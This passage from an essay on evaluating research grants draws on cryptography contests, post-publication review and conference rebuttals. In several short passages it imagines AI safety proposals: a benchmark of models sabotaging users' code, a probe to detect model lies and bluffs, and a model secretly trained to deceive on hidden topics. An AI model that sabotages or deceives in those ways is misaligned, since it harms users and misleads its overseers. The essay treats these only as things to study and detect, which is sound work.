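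Castryck and Decru broke it 25 days later. Their program recovered the key of the lowest-security version in 62 minutes on one processor core. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* reports that Decru had been trying to build on the protocol. When that failed, Decru realised that the approach might work as an attack, and the two searched the literature and found a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani. Castryck said that working out the attack then took a day or two. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on the kind of surfaces the attack used, said, "So shame on me for not thinking about it."

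A poster called Doge Protocol (2022) shared the news on NIST's mailing list the same day, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao replied 14 minutes later that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". He said a change might save the scheme but needed more analysis. By August 10 another paper claimed to break the changed version too. The designers advised against using SIKE, and NIST eliminated it, as Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) describe in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*.

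The attacks improved other candidates. During the second round, researchers broke one version of a scheme called HQC. Its designers replaced that version with ones that resisted the attack, and NIST chose HQC as a standard in March 2025. Critics also found a flaw in the security proof of SPHINCS+, which its designers corrected. Two further attacks cast doubt on the strongest security claims for some versions of SPHINCS+. NIST still selected it, but planned to consider the attacks when deciding which versions to standardise. A grant funder should hope for more cases like HQC, in which the criticism is correct and the project is still worth funding.

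The attacks were also precise enough to show which ideas were still sound. In May 2026 NIST moved nine candidates into the third round of a newer contest for signature algorithms, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). They include UOV, the scheme Rainbow was built on, and SQIsign, which uses the same kind of mathematics as SIKE but doesn't publish the extra information the attack needed.

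People often cite these contests as a success for open criticism, and they mostly are. NIST's Dustin Moody argued this in Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody: Discrediting of SIKE shows PQC evaluation process is working*, but admitted that NIST had been starting to gain confidence in SIKE. Outsiders later broke at least three of the 15 candidates that had survived two rounds of public attack: SIKE and the signature schemes Rainbow and GeMSS. Nobody knows whether the schemes NIST chose have similar faults.

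### Why the attacks settled the matter

The designers had made precise claims, which helped. NIST defined five levels of security and asked each team to say which level each version of its scheme met. A critic who could break a version with less work than its claimed level required had found a fault, regardless of the team's reputation or the elegance of its mathematics.

A working attack is also decisive, because anyone can run it and see whether it returns the secret key. Two days after the attack on SIKE appeared, Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, prepared to demonstrate it in a lecture by solving, in less than five minutes, a smaller version for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Rainbow shows how much this matters. In 2020 Beullens estimated how much work an attack would take, and the Rainbow team disputed the estimate's implications. In 2022 Beullens had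 an attack that a laptop could finish, and NIST dropped the scheme. Most comments on grant proposals are more like the 2020 estimate than the working attack.

Breaking a scheme also helps a cryptographer's career. Beullens presented the attack on Rainbow at CRYPTO, and Castryck and Decru presented theirs at EUROCRYPT, two of the field's leading conferences. The prize money seems to have mattered less, since Decru found the attack while trying to extend the protocol. By contrast, a person who points out a missing control group in a grant application gets only a few replies to their comment and may annoy a colleague.

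The schemes had also been public for a long time, Rainbow for 17 years and SIKE's protocol for 11. But years in public do little to expose flaws unless people are looking for them. Rainbow went more than a decade without a new attack, until the contest gave researchers a reason to return to it. Kani's theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their protocol, but the protocol went unbroken until someone connected the two.

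A short comment period is unlikely to attract that person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the right critic had a 10 percent chance of turning up in any given year. The chance of finding the flaw would be 69 percent over 11 years, but only about 0.4 percent over fifteen days, the most that late readers had in the grantmaking.ai round. Most flaws in grant proposals are much easier to find than SIKE's. A specialist could spot the problem with the lie detector in an afternoon, for example. Short comment periods may work well enough for such flaws, but a funder shouldn't treat two weeks without criticism as evidence that a subtle design is sound.

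Cryptographers have another advantage that is hard to copy. A cryptographic scheme is complete once its designers have written it down, so a critic can attack the scheme itself. A grant proposal describes work not yet done, so an applicant can answer many objections by promising that the finished version will be better. NIST limited such promises by making teams publish a full specification for each round and allowing only modest changes between rounds.

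### Benchmarks, interpretability methods and training programmes

AI safety proposals differ in how many of these conditions they meet. The table compares the broken schemes with typical proposals of three kinds. The entries are judgments rather than measurements, except in the first column of results.

| Condition | Rainbow and SIKE | Benchmark | Interpretability method | Field-building programme |
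|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Yes | If the team says what a score predicts | If the team says what the method will detect | Possible, as a target |
| Decisive test before funding | Yes | Sometimes, on sample tasks | Often, on an open model | Rarely |
| Prestige for the critic | High | Low until people use it | Low until people use it | Very low |
| Time in public before a decision | 17 and 11 years | Usually weeks | Usually weeks | Usually weeks |

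A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Suppose a team wants $150,000 to write 400 coding tasks that measure how readily a model will sabotage its users' software. Critics can dispute the plan if the team makes a claim that could be false, such as "Models that sabotage more of our tasks will also sabotage more real projects," but "We will measure sabotage" is too vague to dispute.

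If the team publishes ten sample tasks, a critic can spend an afternoon running a small, weak model on them. The model might get a perfect safety score simply because it can't write sabotage that works, which would show that the score doesn't distinguish good behaviour from incompetence. The team could then also test whether each model can sabotage the software when told to, and score only the models that can.

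Testing whether the scores predict what models do in real projects would be much harder, because it would require a record of sabotage in those projects. Leaving the tasks public for a long time is also a problem, because AI companies could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The team therefore has a good reason to keep most of the tasks private, and critics would have to judge those from the published samples. Critics also couldn't run a program to settle whether the benchmark will help companies build more dangerous models, which is what Richardson feared about Epoch AI's benchmark.

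Early criticism suits interpretability methods best, at least when the team promises something specific, as the lie detector's makers do. A critic can take a model with public weights, train the same kind of probe on instructed lies, and then tell the model to lie about questions where it holds a mistaken belief, so that it gives the true answer. If the probe reports a lie, that alone proves little, because the model may be trying to deceive. The bargaining game is a better test. If the probe misses nearly all the bluffs, the critic has strong evidence against the plan, and others can repeat the test.

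This would still be less decisive than the attack on SIKE. The applicants could reply that a larger model or a better probe would work, and they might be right. They could make such disputes easier to settle by stating in the proposal which model they will use and what result would make them stop. They could also copy SIKE's small challenges by releasing a model secretly trained to deceive on certain topics and inviting others to find those topics with the proposed method. But many applicants in interpretability promise only to improve our understanding of how models work. Such research can be valuable, but nobody can refute that promise, so critics can say little beyond whether the plan seems interesting.

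Field-building programmes, which recruit and train people, give public technical critics the least to evaluate. Suppose an organisation wants $300,000 to train 20 physicists in AI safety over a summer. It can make a precise prediction, such as that ten of them will work in the field two years later, but the funder has to decide long before then. Even if ten do, some would have switched fields without the programme. A critic can't demonstrate in advance that the teaching won't work, and few people would gain a reputation from trying. Readers who know the organisers or have run similar programmes may offer more useful criticism than a technical specialist, though much of it will be about the team rather than the design.

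The evaluation plan is the exception. If 40 qualified people apply, a critic could suggest choosing the 20 participants at random and following up all 40. With groups this small, the comparison would detect only a large effect. If ten of the 20 participants were later working in the field, compared with six of the 20 people not chosen, the difference could easily be due to chance. The organisers might combine several years' results, or decide that the programme is worth running without such a test. They would need to hear the suggestion before sending out the first offers, because afterwards they can no longer choose that year's participants at random.

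## Criticism after publication

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that helped promote austerity policies in Europe. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found an error in a crucial spreadsheet, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts. Nobody reading a proposal could have found that error, because the spreadsheet didn't exist yet. In post-publication review, readers have data, code and images to check, and sometimes years to check them, but the research has already been paid for.

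### What PubPeer's users find

PubPeer, the comment site that outlasted PubMed Commons, accepts comments on any publication with a standard identifier, including preprints. Under the rules in its *Frequently asked questions*, commenters must rely on facts that readers can verify and may not accuse anyone of misconduct. Moderators read anonymous comments before posting them, which can take up to a week. They reject comments with obvious mistakes but don't otherwise judge whether a comment is scientifically right. The site alerts the paper's authors, who can reply under their own names. It usually leaves a comment up even after a convincing reply.

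Some of these rules would suit a grant platform. Commenters are supposed to demonstrate a problem, not just assert it, and explain how it affects the paper's conclusions. But moderators will probably reject a comment that asks for "a different paper". That makes sense once the authors have finished their experiment, but while they are still planning it, a request for a different experiment may be the most useful comment they get.

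Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, sorted 17,244 papers by what PubPeer users had said about them up to January 2020. They then checked which had an editorial notice, meaning a correction, a retraction or an expression of concern (a warning that the paper may be unreliable).

| Subject of the comments | Share of papers | Of these, papers with a notice |
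|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images or data | 63.7% | 20.5% |
| Disputes over methods, results or interpretation | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Plagiarism, fake peer review and other publishing fraud | 9.8% | 29.4% |
| Methodological flaws, such as misused statistics | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Honest errors | 2.4% | 21.1% |
| Missing information | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Praise | 0.8% | 1.5% |

These figures leave out 11,469 automated posts, many of them by statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent statistics. Including them would raise the share of statistical complaints.

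Most of the problems PubPeer's users find have little to do with a study's design. A manipulated image, for example, is a fault in how researchers carried out or reported the work, and no reviewer could have seen it in the plan. Design flaws would mostly be classed as disputes or methodological flaws, two categories that together cover about a fifth of the papers. Journals published notices for only 4.3 percent of the disputed papers. Many of the critics may have been wrong. But while anyone can see that two images are the same, experts can disagree about whether an experiment tested the right thing, and editors then have no obvious notice to publish.

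Of the papers with alleged errors or fraud, 21.5 percent had a notice from the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimate that the share would reach 34 percent for papers published in 2019, once journals had had time to act. Corrections typically came 296 days after the comment, and retractions 541 days.

In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (deevybee, 2026) examined 800 papers that had at least 100 citations and that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. PubPeer users had commented on 58 percent of them beforehand, and ten commenters were the first to raise concerns about 27 percent of the papers. Most public comments don't lead to a retraction, however.

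Some of those retractions would have happened without the comments. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) came closer to isolating the effect of publicity by comparing 274 papers whose data people had questioned online with 223 they had questioned only in private. Journals corrected or retracted 23 percent of the public group and a much smaller share of the private one. The papers were not assigned to the groups at random, and people may have publicised the clearest cases. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that publicising a criticism pressures an institution to act on it.

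Critics who complain to journals privately can wait years for a decision. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers' complaints to editors and publishers about 891 suspect papers from 2017 onward. By April 2024 the researchers had decisions on 30 percent. Allowing for the unresolved cases, the median wait was 38 months. In 86 percent of the decided cases, the journal retracted the paper or published an expression of concern, so most of those complaints seem to have been sound, unless editors dealt with the easiest ones first.

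### Letters to the editor

A critic who wants a journal to publish an objection often has to be quick and brief. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, looked at 15 leading journals in each of 22 fields. Of these 330 journals, 207 accepted critiques of their papers as letters, commentaries or online comments. Where journals set limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words within three weeks, and the *Lancet* up to 250 words within two. Some journals with strict rules for letters were more relaxed about online comments.

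Deadlines like these exclude the critics who catch the flaws that are hardest to find. A 12-week limit would have excluded Castryck and Decru's attack on the protocol behind SIKE, which came about 11 years after the protocol was published.

Hardwicke and his colleagues then picked 2,066 papers from 2018, ten from nearly every journal that accepted critiques. Only 39 of them, or 1.9 percent, had a critique linked from their web page. Journals may not always add the link, and counting the critiques themselves gave a higher figure of about six per hundred research papers. Clinical medicine had the highest share of papers with critiques, at 13 percent. Seven of the 15 computer science journals accepted critiques, but none of their sampled papers had one. This is weak evidence about AI research, most of which appears at conferences or as preprints.

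The 39 papers had drawn 58 critiques, of which 45 questioned the interpretation, 19 the design and 19 the analysis. People who write to journals therefore seem more interested in design than people who post on PubPeer. But half of the critiques were about 250 words or shorter, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Two critiques led to a correction. Authors replied to 44 and said in 41 of those replies that their main claims still stood.

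Published critical letters also seem to have little effect on other researchers. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 3,000 such letters in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and several physics journals. It matched each criticised paper with a similar uncriticised one and found no clear difference in how often the two were later cited. The criticised researchers' later output and citations didn't measurably suffer either. In the general science journals, only about 10 percent of the papers that cited a criticised article also cited the letter, and the share fell over time.

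Chen and colleagues think most researchers never see the letters. Citations are a rough measure, since people also cite papers they distrust. But a grantmaker who prepared for a decision by reading a field's best-known papers would probably miss the published objections to them.

### Paying people to find errors

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, recruits critics instead of waiting for them to volunteer. It is modelled on the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report faults in their programs. According to the university's project description, *ERROR*, it runs from February 2024 to January 2028 on 250,000 Swiss francs. It aims to check more than 100 influential papers, beginning with psychology, and Nature reported plans to cover AI research too.

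Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs a paper, which was about $1,100 when the programme began. They also get a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors, with the most for those that lead to a major correction or a retraction, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*. The programme's staff decide how severe an error is, so reviewers can't raise their own pay by exaggerating. Authors have to agree to the check, and they get paid too if their work proves reliable. (PubPeer has tried something simpler. In 2024 it offered $1,000 awards for selected comments.)

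If all 100 papers had errors serious enough to earn the full bonus, reviewers alone would cost 350,000 francs, so the budget assumes that most papers don't have errors that serious. When The Transmitter published *Bounty hunting for blunders* in 2024, the programme had finished one review, of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, and had 12 under way.

The programme has since found at least one serious problem. A 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues linked American police killings of Black people to racial bias among local residents. Its abstract concluded that only the implicit prejudices and stereotypes of white residents were associated with disproportionate killings. The programme's *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* found this conclusion unsupported after reviewers re-examined the assumptions behind it, and rated the fault a major error affecting a core conclusion.

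Authors can refuse to take part in ERROR, and had already done so for two selected papers when the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP covered the programme. Authors who suspect a problem in their work have the most reason to refuse, which biases ERROR's results and could make published research look better than it is.

A funder could avoid this by making grants conditional on consent to a later check. Even at ERROR's highest rate, checking the main paper from a $200,000 project would cost less than 2 percent of the grant. That seems cheap if the funder is considering giving the team more money.

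### An impossible puzzle in an AI paper

Critics of AI research can respond much faster than critics who depend on a journal. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before they answer) on puzzles of increasing size. The models' accuracy collapsed to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Many commentators took this as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning.

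Within days, readers spotted problems with two of the puzzles. In one, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The models failed versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but those versions have no solution. The other puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. The models had to write out every move, so they could run out of room however well they understood the puzzle.

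Alex Lawsen, who worked at Coefficient Giving, set out both objections on June 10 in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short response written with Anthropic's Claude. Lawsen later said it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Readers could still easily check the main objections without trusting Lawsen.

In early July, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river crossings that had a solution, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they let the models work in stages, which should have kept them from running out of space, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The critics had been right about the river crossing but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

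The exchange took about a month, partly because the critics didn't need an editor's permission and partly because the paper was famous. An obscure preprint with the same fault might have gone unread for years.

Both faults were design flaws that could be seen before anyone ran a model. A careful reader could have found the first from a proposal that mentioned six pairs and a boat for three, and the second by multiplying the number of moves by the length of each. The applicants could have fixed the river crossing just by leaving out the impossible versions. Instead, the correction came after many people had drawn conclusions from the result.

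### Using criticism to decide on the next grant

A funder can't learn how often a team makes mistakes by counting the errors critics found, because critics choose what to read. Chen and colleagues found that criticised papers were more highly cited than most papers in the same journal. In *PNAS*, where this was clearest, criticised papers ranked at the 68th percentile for citations on average. Other critics read a paper because something made them suspicious, such as an odd image or problems in an author's earlier work.

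For *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025), Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues used software to check the images in all 608 papers they could find on a type of brain haemorrhage in animals. They judged 243 of the papers, or 40 percent, problematic. Other PubPeer users had identified only five of these, so someone relying on those users' comments would have put the rate of problem papers at under 1 percent. Others might have found a few more if the team hadn't got there first, but hardly enough to close the gap.

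Suppose two teams apply to renew their grants. Critics have posted a dozen objections to one team's work and none to the other's. The first team may be careless, or it may have 50 times as many readers. A funder should read the objections to see whether any are correct and serious, but it can infer almost nothing from the lack of objections to the other team's work. To compare the teams fairly, the funder would have to pay someone to check the same number of papers from each.

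Criticism of finished work also comes too late to save the money spent on it, but it may keep the next grant from being wasted. Aquarius and colleagues set out to find treatments worth testing in patients, with money from the Dutch health research funder ZonMw. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, but doctors still have no effective treatment. The team abandoned the original question after seeing how many of the papers had problems. Anyone planning to fund a clinical trial of one of those compounds now has good reason to check the animal studies first.

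In AI safety, a follow-up grant can be far larger than the first, as it was for Timaeus. If such a project's early results had a serious flaw, a critic who pointed it out after publication could still influence nearly all of the funding. The funder could read the criticism and ask its own experts instead of waiting years for a journal's decision.

It might not want to, though. Hardwicke told Times Higher Education (*World's top journals ‘limiting critiques’*) that journals have a conflict of interest when they handle criticism of papers they chose to publish. He suggested appointing an independent editor to handle such criticism. A grantmaker who recommended the first grant has a similar conflict when deciding on the second, and could ask a colleague who had no part in the original decision to assess any criticism.

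It is unclear whether any AI safety funder routinely looks for published criticism before renewing a grant. Governments have started to tie funding to research misconduct. In Vietnam, researchers who break integrity rules now face bans and funding cuts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Such penalties may deter fraud, but applying them to honest design flaws would give grantees a strong reason to hide those flaws. Retraction Watch instead offers a $2,500 prize to scientists who find and correct substantial errors in their own published work. A funder could similarly count a grantee's prompt correction in favour of renewal.

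## Whether proposers' replies end questions too early

Applicants usually get to answer their critics. A good answer can save a sound project from a mistaken objection, but an empty one may make a real problem look solved. Suppose a reader objects that the imaginary lie detector may only be detecting the instruction to lie, and the applicants reply, "Thanks, we're aware of this and will control for it." A busy grantmaker sees that the concern got a response and moves on.

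That reply is a reassurance, because the applicants say the concern is handled but give no evidence that a reader could check. A reassurance may make people less likely to pursue a valid concern than no reply would. This would be a form of premature closure, in which an inquiry ends before anyone has answered its original question.

Silence after an objection and a reply doesn't prove that the reply ended the question too early. The applicants may have given a good answer, such as "We tried the probe on 200 bluffs from a bargaining game, and it caught 170 of them. The data are here." Or nobody may have been interested, and the thread would have ended even without a reply. To show that a reassurance ended a question too early, someone would have to judge that it left a valid concern unanswered, and also find out how often readers pursue similar concerns that get no reply. Several researchers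 have judged the quality of replies, but nobody seems to have compared how often readers pursue concerns with and without a reply.

A reassurance is very weak evidence. Suppose a grantmaker thinks there is an even chance that the applicants have a way to control for the instruction. If 95 percent of applicants who have one would say so, and 80 percent of those who don't would say the same, the reply should raise the grantmaker's estimate from 50 to 54 percent. If the applicants instead describe a specific test, which 90 percent of those with a control could do but only 10 percent of the others could, the estimate should rise from 50 to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but a statement that almost any applicant would make should barely change anyone's mind. A promise to run a particular test by a certain date falls between these two replies. It is little evidence that the design works,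 but readers can check later whether the applicants kept it.

### Replies to criticism in medical journals

The closest study of the problem looked at rapid responses, the electronic letters that readers can post below papers in the *BMJ*. Gøtzsche and colleagues, two of them *BMJ* editors, published it in 2010, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post-publication Review* (2010) describes the results. Readers had raised a substantive criticism, meaning one that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable, of 105 of the 350 research papers studied from October 2005 to September 2007. Authors had replied to the criticism of 47 of these papers, or 45 percent.

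Two editors rated each criticism as minor, moderate or major. The average severity was 2.2 out of 3 both for the criticisms that authors answered and for those they ignored, so authors were no more likely to reply to more severe criticisms. The editors and the critics then separately rated whether each reply had addressed the criticism fully (1), partly (2) or not at all (3). The editors thought that a typical reply had dealt with most of the problem (an average of 1.4), while the critics thought that it had dealt with less than half (2.3). By both groups' ratings, authors answered severe criticisms as well as minor ones.

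Gøtzsche speculated that editors may be lenient because they are defending their decision to publish the paper, or because they know less about the subject than the critic does. Either explanation is consistent with editors closing questions too early, since an editor who wants the matter to be over, or can't follow the argument, could easily mistake a confident reply for an answer.

But the critics weren't neutral either. Someone who has publicly called a paper unreliable is unlikely to agree that two paragraphs from its authors settled the matter. The study would be more convincing if independent experts had also rated the replies. It mainly measured how severe the criticisms were and how well authors answered them, not whether anyone pursued the criticisms further. If readers forgot the 58 unanswered criticisms just as quickly as the 47 answered ones, the replies did no harm.

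An editorial published with the study, *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* (Schriger and Altman, 2010), made the dull explanation seem likely. Schriger and Altman noted that earlier studies had also found post-publication review wanting, and complained that each new paper joins a heap of monologues and that "Few read it and fewer care." They also argued for an independent letters editor, as Hardwicke did years later. The *BMJ* now tells authors, in *Rapid responses*, that they have an academic duty to respond to substantive criticism. This should produce more replies, but they won't be better unless someone checks them. Gøtzsche and his colleagues had recommended that editors follow up on inadequate replies, and send the exchange to outside reviewers when they don't know enough to judge it.

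### What authors write when a critic is right

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked more closely at what authors write. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to name the outcomes they will measure, so that they can't pick out the flattering ones afterwards. Goldacre's team checked the trials in five leading medical journals against these lists and sent the journals 58 letters about trials whose authors had dropped or added outcomes without saying so.

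The journals published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received, and the *Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish the ones it accepted. Twenty teams of authors replied, and Goldacre and colleagues found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies.

Several of these were reassurances that the authors hadn't meant to manipulate their findings, or that the discrepancies were unlikely to affect the main results. One team mentioned that its 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the trial, which had nothing to do with the missing outcomes.

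Another team replied that it would report some of the missing outcomes in a later publication and had stated this in its original paper. Goldacre's team couldn't find the statement and wrote again to ask where it was. The journal didn't publish the second letter, and the trial team didn't answer it. Readers of the journal would therefore have seen the criticism and a confident reply, but not the follow-up question. This is a clear example of a question that ended too early, though it ended because the journal stopped publishing the exchange, not because readers were satisfied.

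Goldacre's team wrote the letters and then helped classify the replies, so they were judging a dispute they were part of, much like the *BMJ*'s critics. This is less of a problem because anyone can compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones. But some of the disagreement was about definitions. One team had measured depression and anxiety several times over two years, and objected when Goldacre's team counted each measurement as a separate outcome, which produced 21 unannounced outcomes in a single paper. The reporting guidelines supported the count, but a reasonable person could think it exaggerated the problem.

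Authors sometimes engage with the science more than their critics do. Wiebe, Flynn and Branas (2017), in *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns*, examined the correspondence about 16 studies of whether a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide or homicide. Of 24 letters from readers, 30 percent contained no scientific discussion and 17 percent attacked the authors' character. Authors wrote only six replies, but all six discussed the science and addressed every criticism in the letters they answered. Wiebe and Branas do this kind of research and had written such replies themselves, so they aren't neutral. Still, their examples show why a funder shouldn't assume the critic is right whenever the two sides disagree about a reply.

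Authors concede more when a journal can reject their work, but mainly on small points. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* examined comments on papers that journals later accepted. Authors changed the paper in response to 82 percent of the comments that called for a response. They fixed all 28 problems with how statistics were reported. But they made changes for only 16 of the 31 comments that raised a problem with the methods, and 16 of the 43 that asked for different or additional analyses. When they refused, they usually explained why.

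Many of the refusals may have been right. But all of these papers were accepted, so the editors must have been content to leave about half of the alleged problems with methods as they were. Grant applicants should find it easier to concede such points, because they haven't done the work yet.

### Conference reviewers who don't change their minds

Studies of computer science conferences suggest the opposite problem, that replies may have too little effect. At many of these conferences, authors can answer their reviews in a rebuttal before the final decision, and reviewers can then change their scores. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey from one conference in which 96 percent of authors wanted the chance to write one. It also quotes a chair of another conference, who called rebuttals "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic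 to authors".

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports similar counts for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Conference | Scores | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged |
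|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 87.3% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23.1% | 1.4% | 75.5% |

At ACL, reviewers saw the authors' reply and the other reviewers' opinions at the same stage, so either could have changed their minds. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by building a statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They graded the model on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing "no change" earns 0.30. The model earned 0.53 using only the reviewers' scores, 0.34 using only features of the reply, such as its length, politeness and specificity, and 0.54 using both. Adding the reply's features therefore barely improved the predictions. The strongest predictor was how far a reviewer's score was from the other reviewers' scores.

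The model probably underrates good replies because it could measure whether a reply was specific, but not whether it was correct. Replies seemed to matter a little more for borderline papers, where a small change in the score could decide the outcome.

Reassurance doesn't seem to have impressed reviewers at ACL. Replies that came before a higher score tended to refer to particular lines and tables in the paper, while those that came before a lower score more often contained phrases such as "will add more". The two groups had only 180 replies in total, so this is suggestive at best. When Gao's team rated replies to about 300 criticisms by hand, the weak ones were usually polite, admitted the problem and promised vaguely to look into it. Many of the strong ones disagreed with the critic and explained why the request was too hard or outside the scope of the work, which can be an excellent reply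 without fixing the flaw.

Scores at ICLR change more, and almost always upwards. Excluding withdrawn papers, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30 percent of scores in 2025. The conference accepted 56 percent of papers with at least one raised score that year, compared with 8 percent of those whose scores stayed the same. The researchers point out that the records don't show whether score changes influenced decisions or followed them.

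The difference between the conferences may exist because anyone can read the exchanges at ICLR, whereas those at ACL were private. A reviewer might find it awkward to keep a low score in public after a courteous, detailed reply. This would fit the journal trials in which named reviewers recommended rejection less often. But the conferences also differed in size, year and scoring scale, and ICLR lets authors and reviewers exchange several replies, so publicity may have played no part in the difference.

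Rising scores could mean that authors are good at clearing up misunderstandings, or that reviewers give in too easily. Reviewers who started out below the others raised their scores most often. In 2025, two reviews of the same paper correlated at only 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after. There is some reason to doubt that the reviewers were converging on the truth. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers. The committees' mean scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion had taught each committee much about a paper, the two committees should have agreed more with each other, not only among their own members.

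*What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) found that 18 percent of rebuttals were followed by a higher score, compared with about 3 percent of 3,089 reviews that authors didn't answer. Most of this difference could come from the papers rather than the replies, because authors often stay silent when the reviews are so negative that they have given up.

None of these figures directly measures whether a reviewer pursued a question. An unchanged score might come from a reviewer who read the reply and asked more questions, or from one who never opened it. At ICLR in 2025, authors replied to 66 percent of the reviews whose scores didn't change, but reviewers took part in the discussion for only 39 percent of them. So in at least 27 percent of these cases, the author replied and the reviewer posted nothing further. Nobody knows how many of those reviewers were satisfied,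 unconvinced or simply busy.

At ICLR, an unresolved question can hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. *Paper Copilot* (2025) suggests that when reviewers of a fairly well-rated paper continue to disagree, this often reflects unresolved concerns and leads to rejection. On most grant platforms, applicants face no consequences for leaving a critic's question unanswered.

### A test with a reply nobody could dispute

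Authors often complain that reviewers ignore even a strong rebuttal. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate after learning something new. Anchoring is hard to test at a real conference, because a reviewer who doesn't change their mind may think the rebuttal was weak. Liu and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the new information was beyond dispute.

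They recruited 108 computer scientists, nearly all of them doctoral students, and asked each to review the same fake paper on a half-hour video call. They told participants that the study was about the use of animations in papers. The paper's main result was an animated graph that showed a rating rising from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Half of the participants saw the graph as intended. The other half saw a frozen frame that showed a rise only to 2.23, so the method appeared to do almost nothing. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

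If the participants were anchored, their revised scores should have been lower than those of people who saw the working graph from the start.

| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised | Working graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score, which covered how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions, rose to the other group's level. The overall score closed about three-quarters of the gap. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

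The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only about half a point, so it would have been hard to detect whether people failed to raise it again. An experimenter was also waiting on the call for them to revise their scores, which may have made them more willing to do so than a reviewer working alone.

The conditions also favored the author. The website was at fault, so participants had no reason to blame anyone, and they could see the corrected result for themselves. It's encouraging that reviewers can change their minds when the evidence is clear. But a corrected graph is very different from a reassurance, and the experiment didn't test how the same people would have responded if the author had merely told them that the real results were much better.

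### Who has to be satisfied

The *BMJ* study suggests that replies satisfy people too easily, while the conference studies suggest that they change too little. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the people judging the replies had different roles. Most of the conference reviewers, who had raised the objections, kept their scores. The *BMJ*'s critics were also hard to satisfy, but its editors, who hadn't raised the objections, thought the replies were good enough.

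Like the editors, a grantmaker reading a comment thread is weighing someone else's objection, may know less about the method than the critic, and may already like the project. So a proposer's reassurance is probably more likely to mislead the grantmaker than the critic. The rebuttal studies provide little evidence about this, because they mostly tracked what the critics did.

The two kinds of research still conflict on whether judges are too easily persuaded. Counting score changes or satisfied editors can't settle this, because someone would first have to determine which replies deserved to persuade. A reviewer who keeps a low score after a good reply and one who raises it after an empty reply are both wrong, but if their errors cancel out, the average will look fine.

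For the questioning to continue, a critic who is unconvinced by a reply also has to write back. Beullens did this after Rainbow's designers disputed the first attacks, and was able to publish the better attack as a conference paper. A volunteer who has spent an evening on a stranger's grant application has much less reason to write a second comment, particularly if the first got a polite reply and asking again would seem rude.

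### Doctors who stop looking and an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

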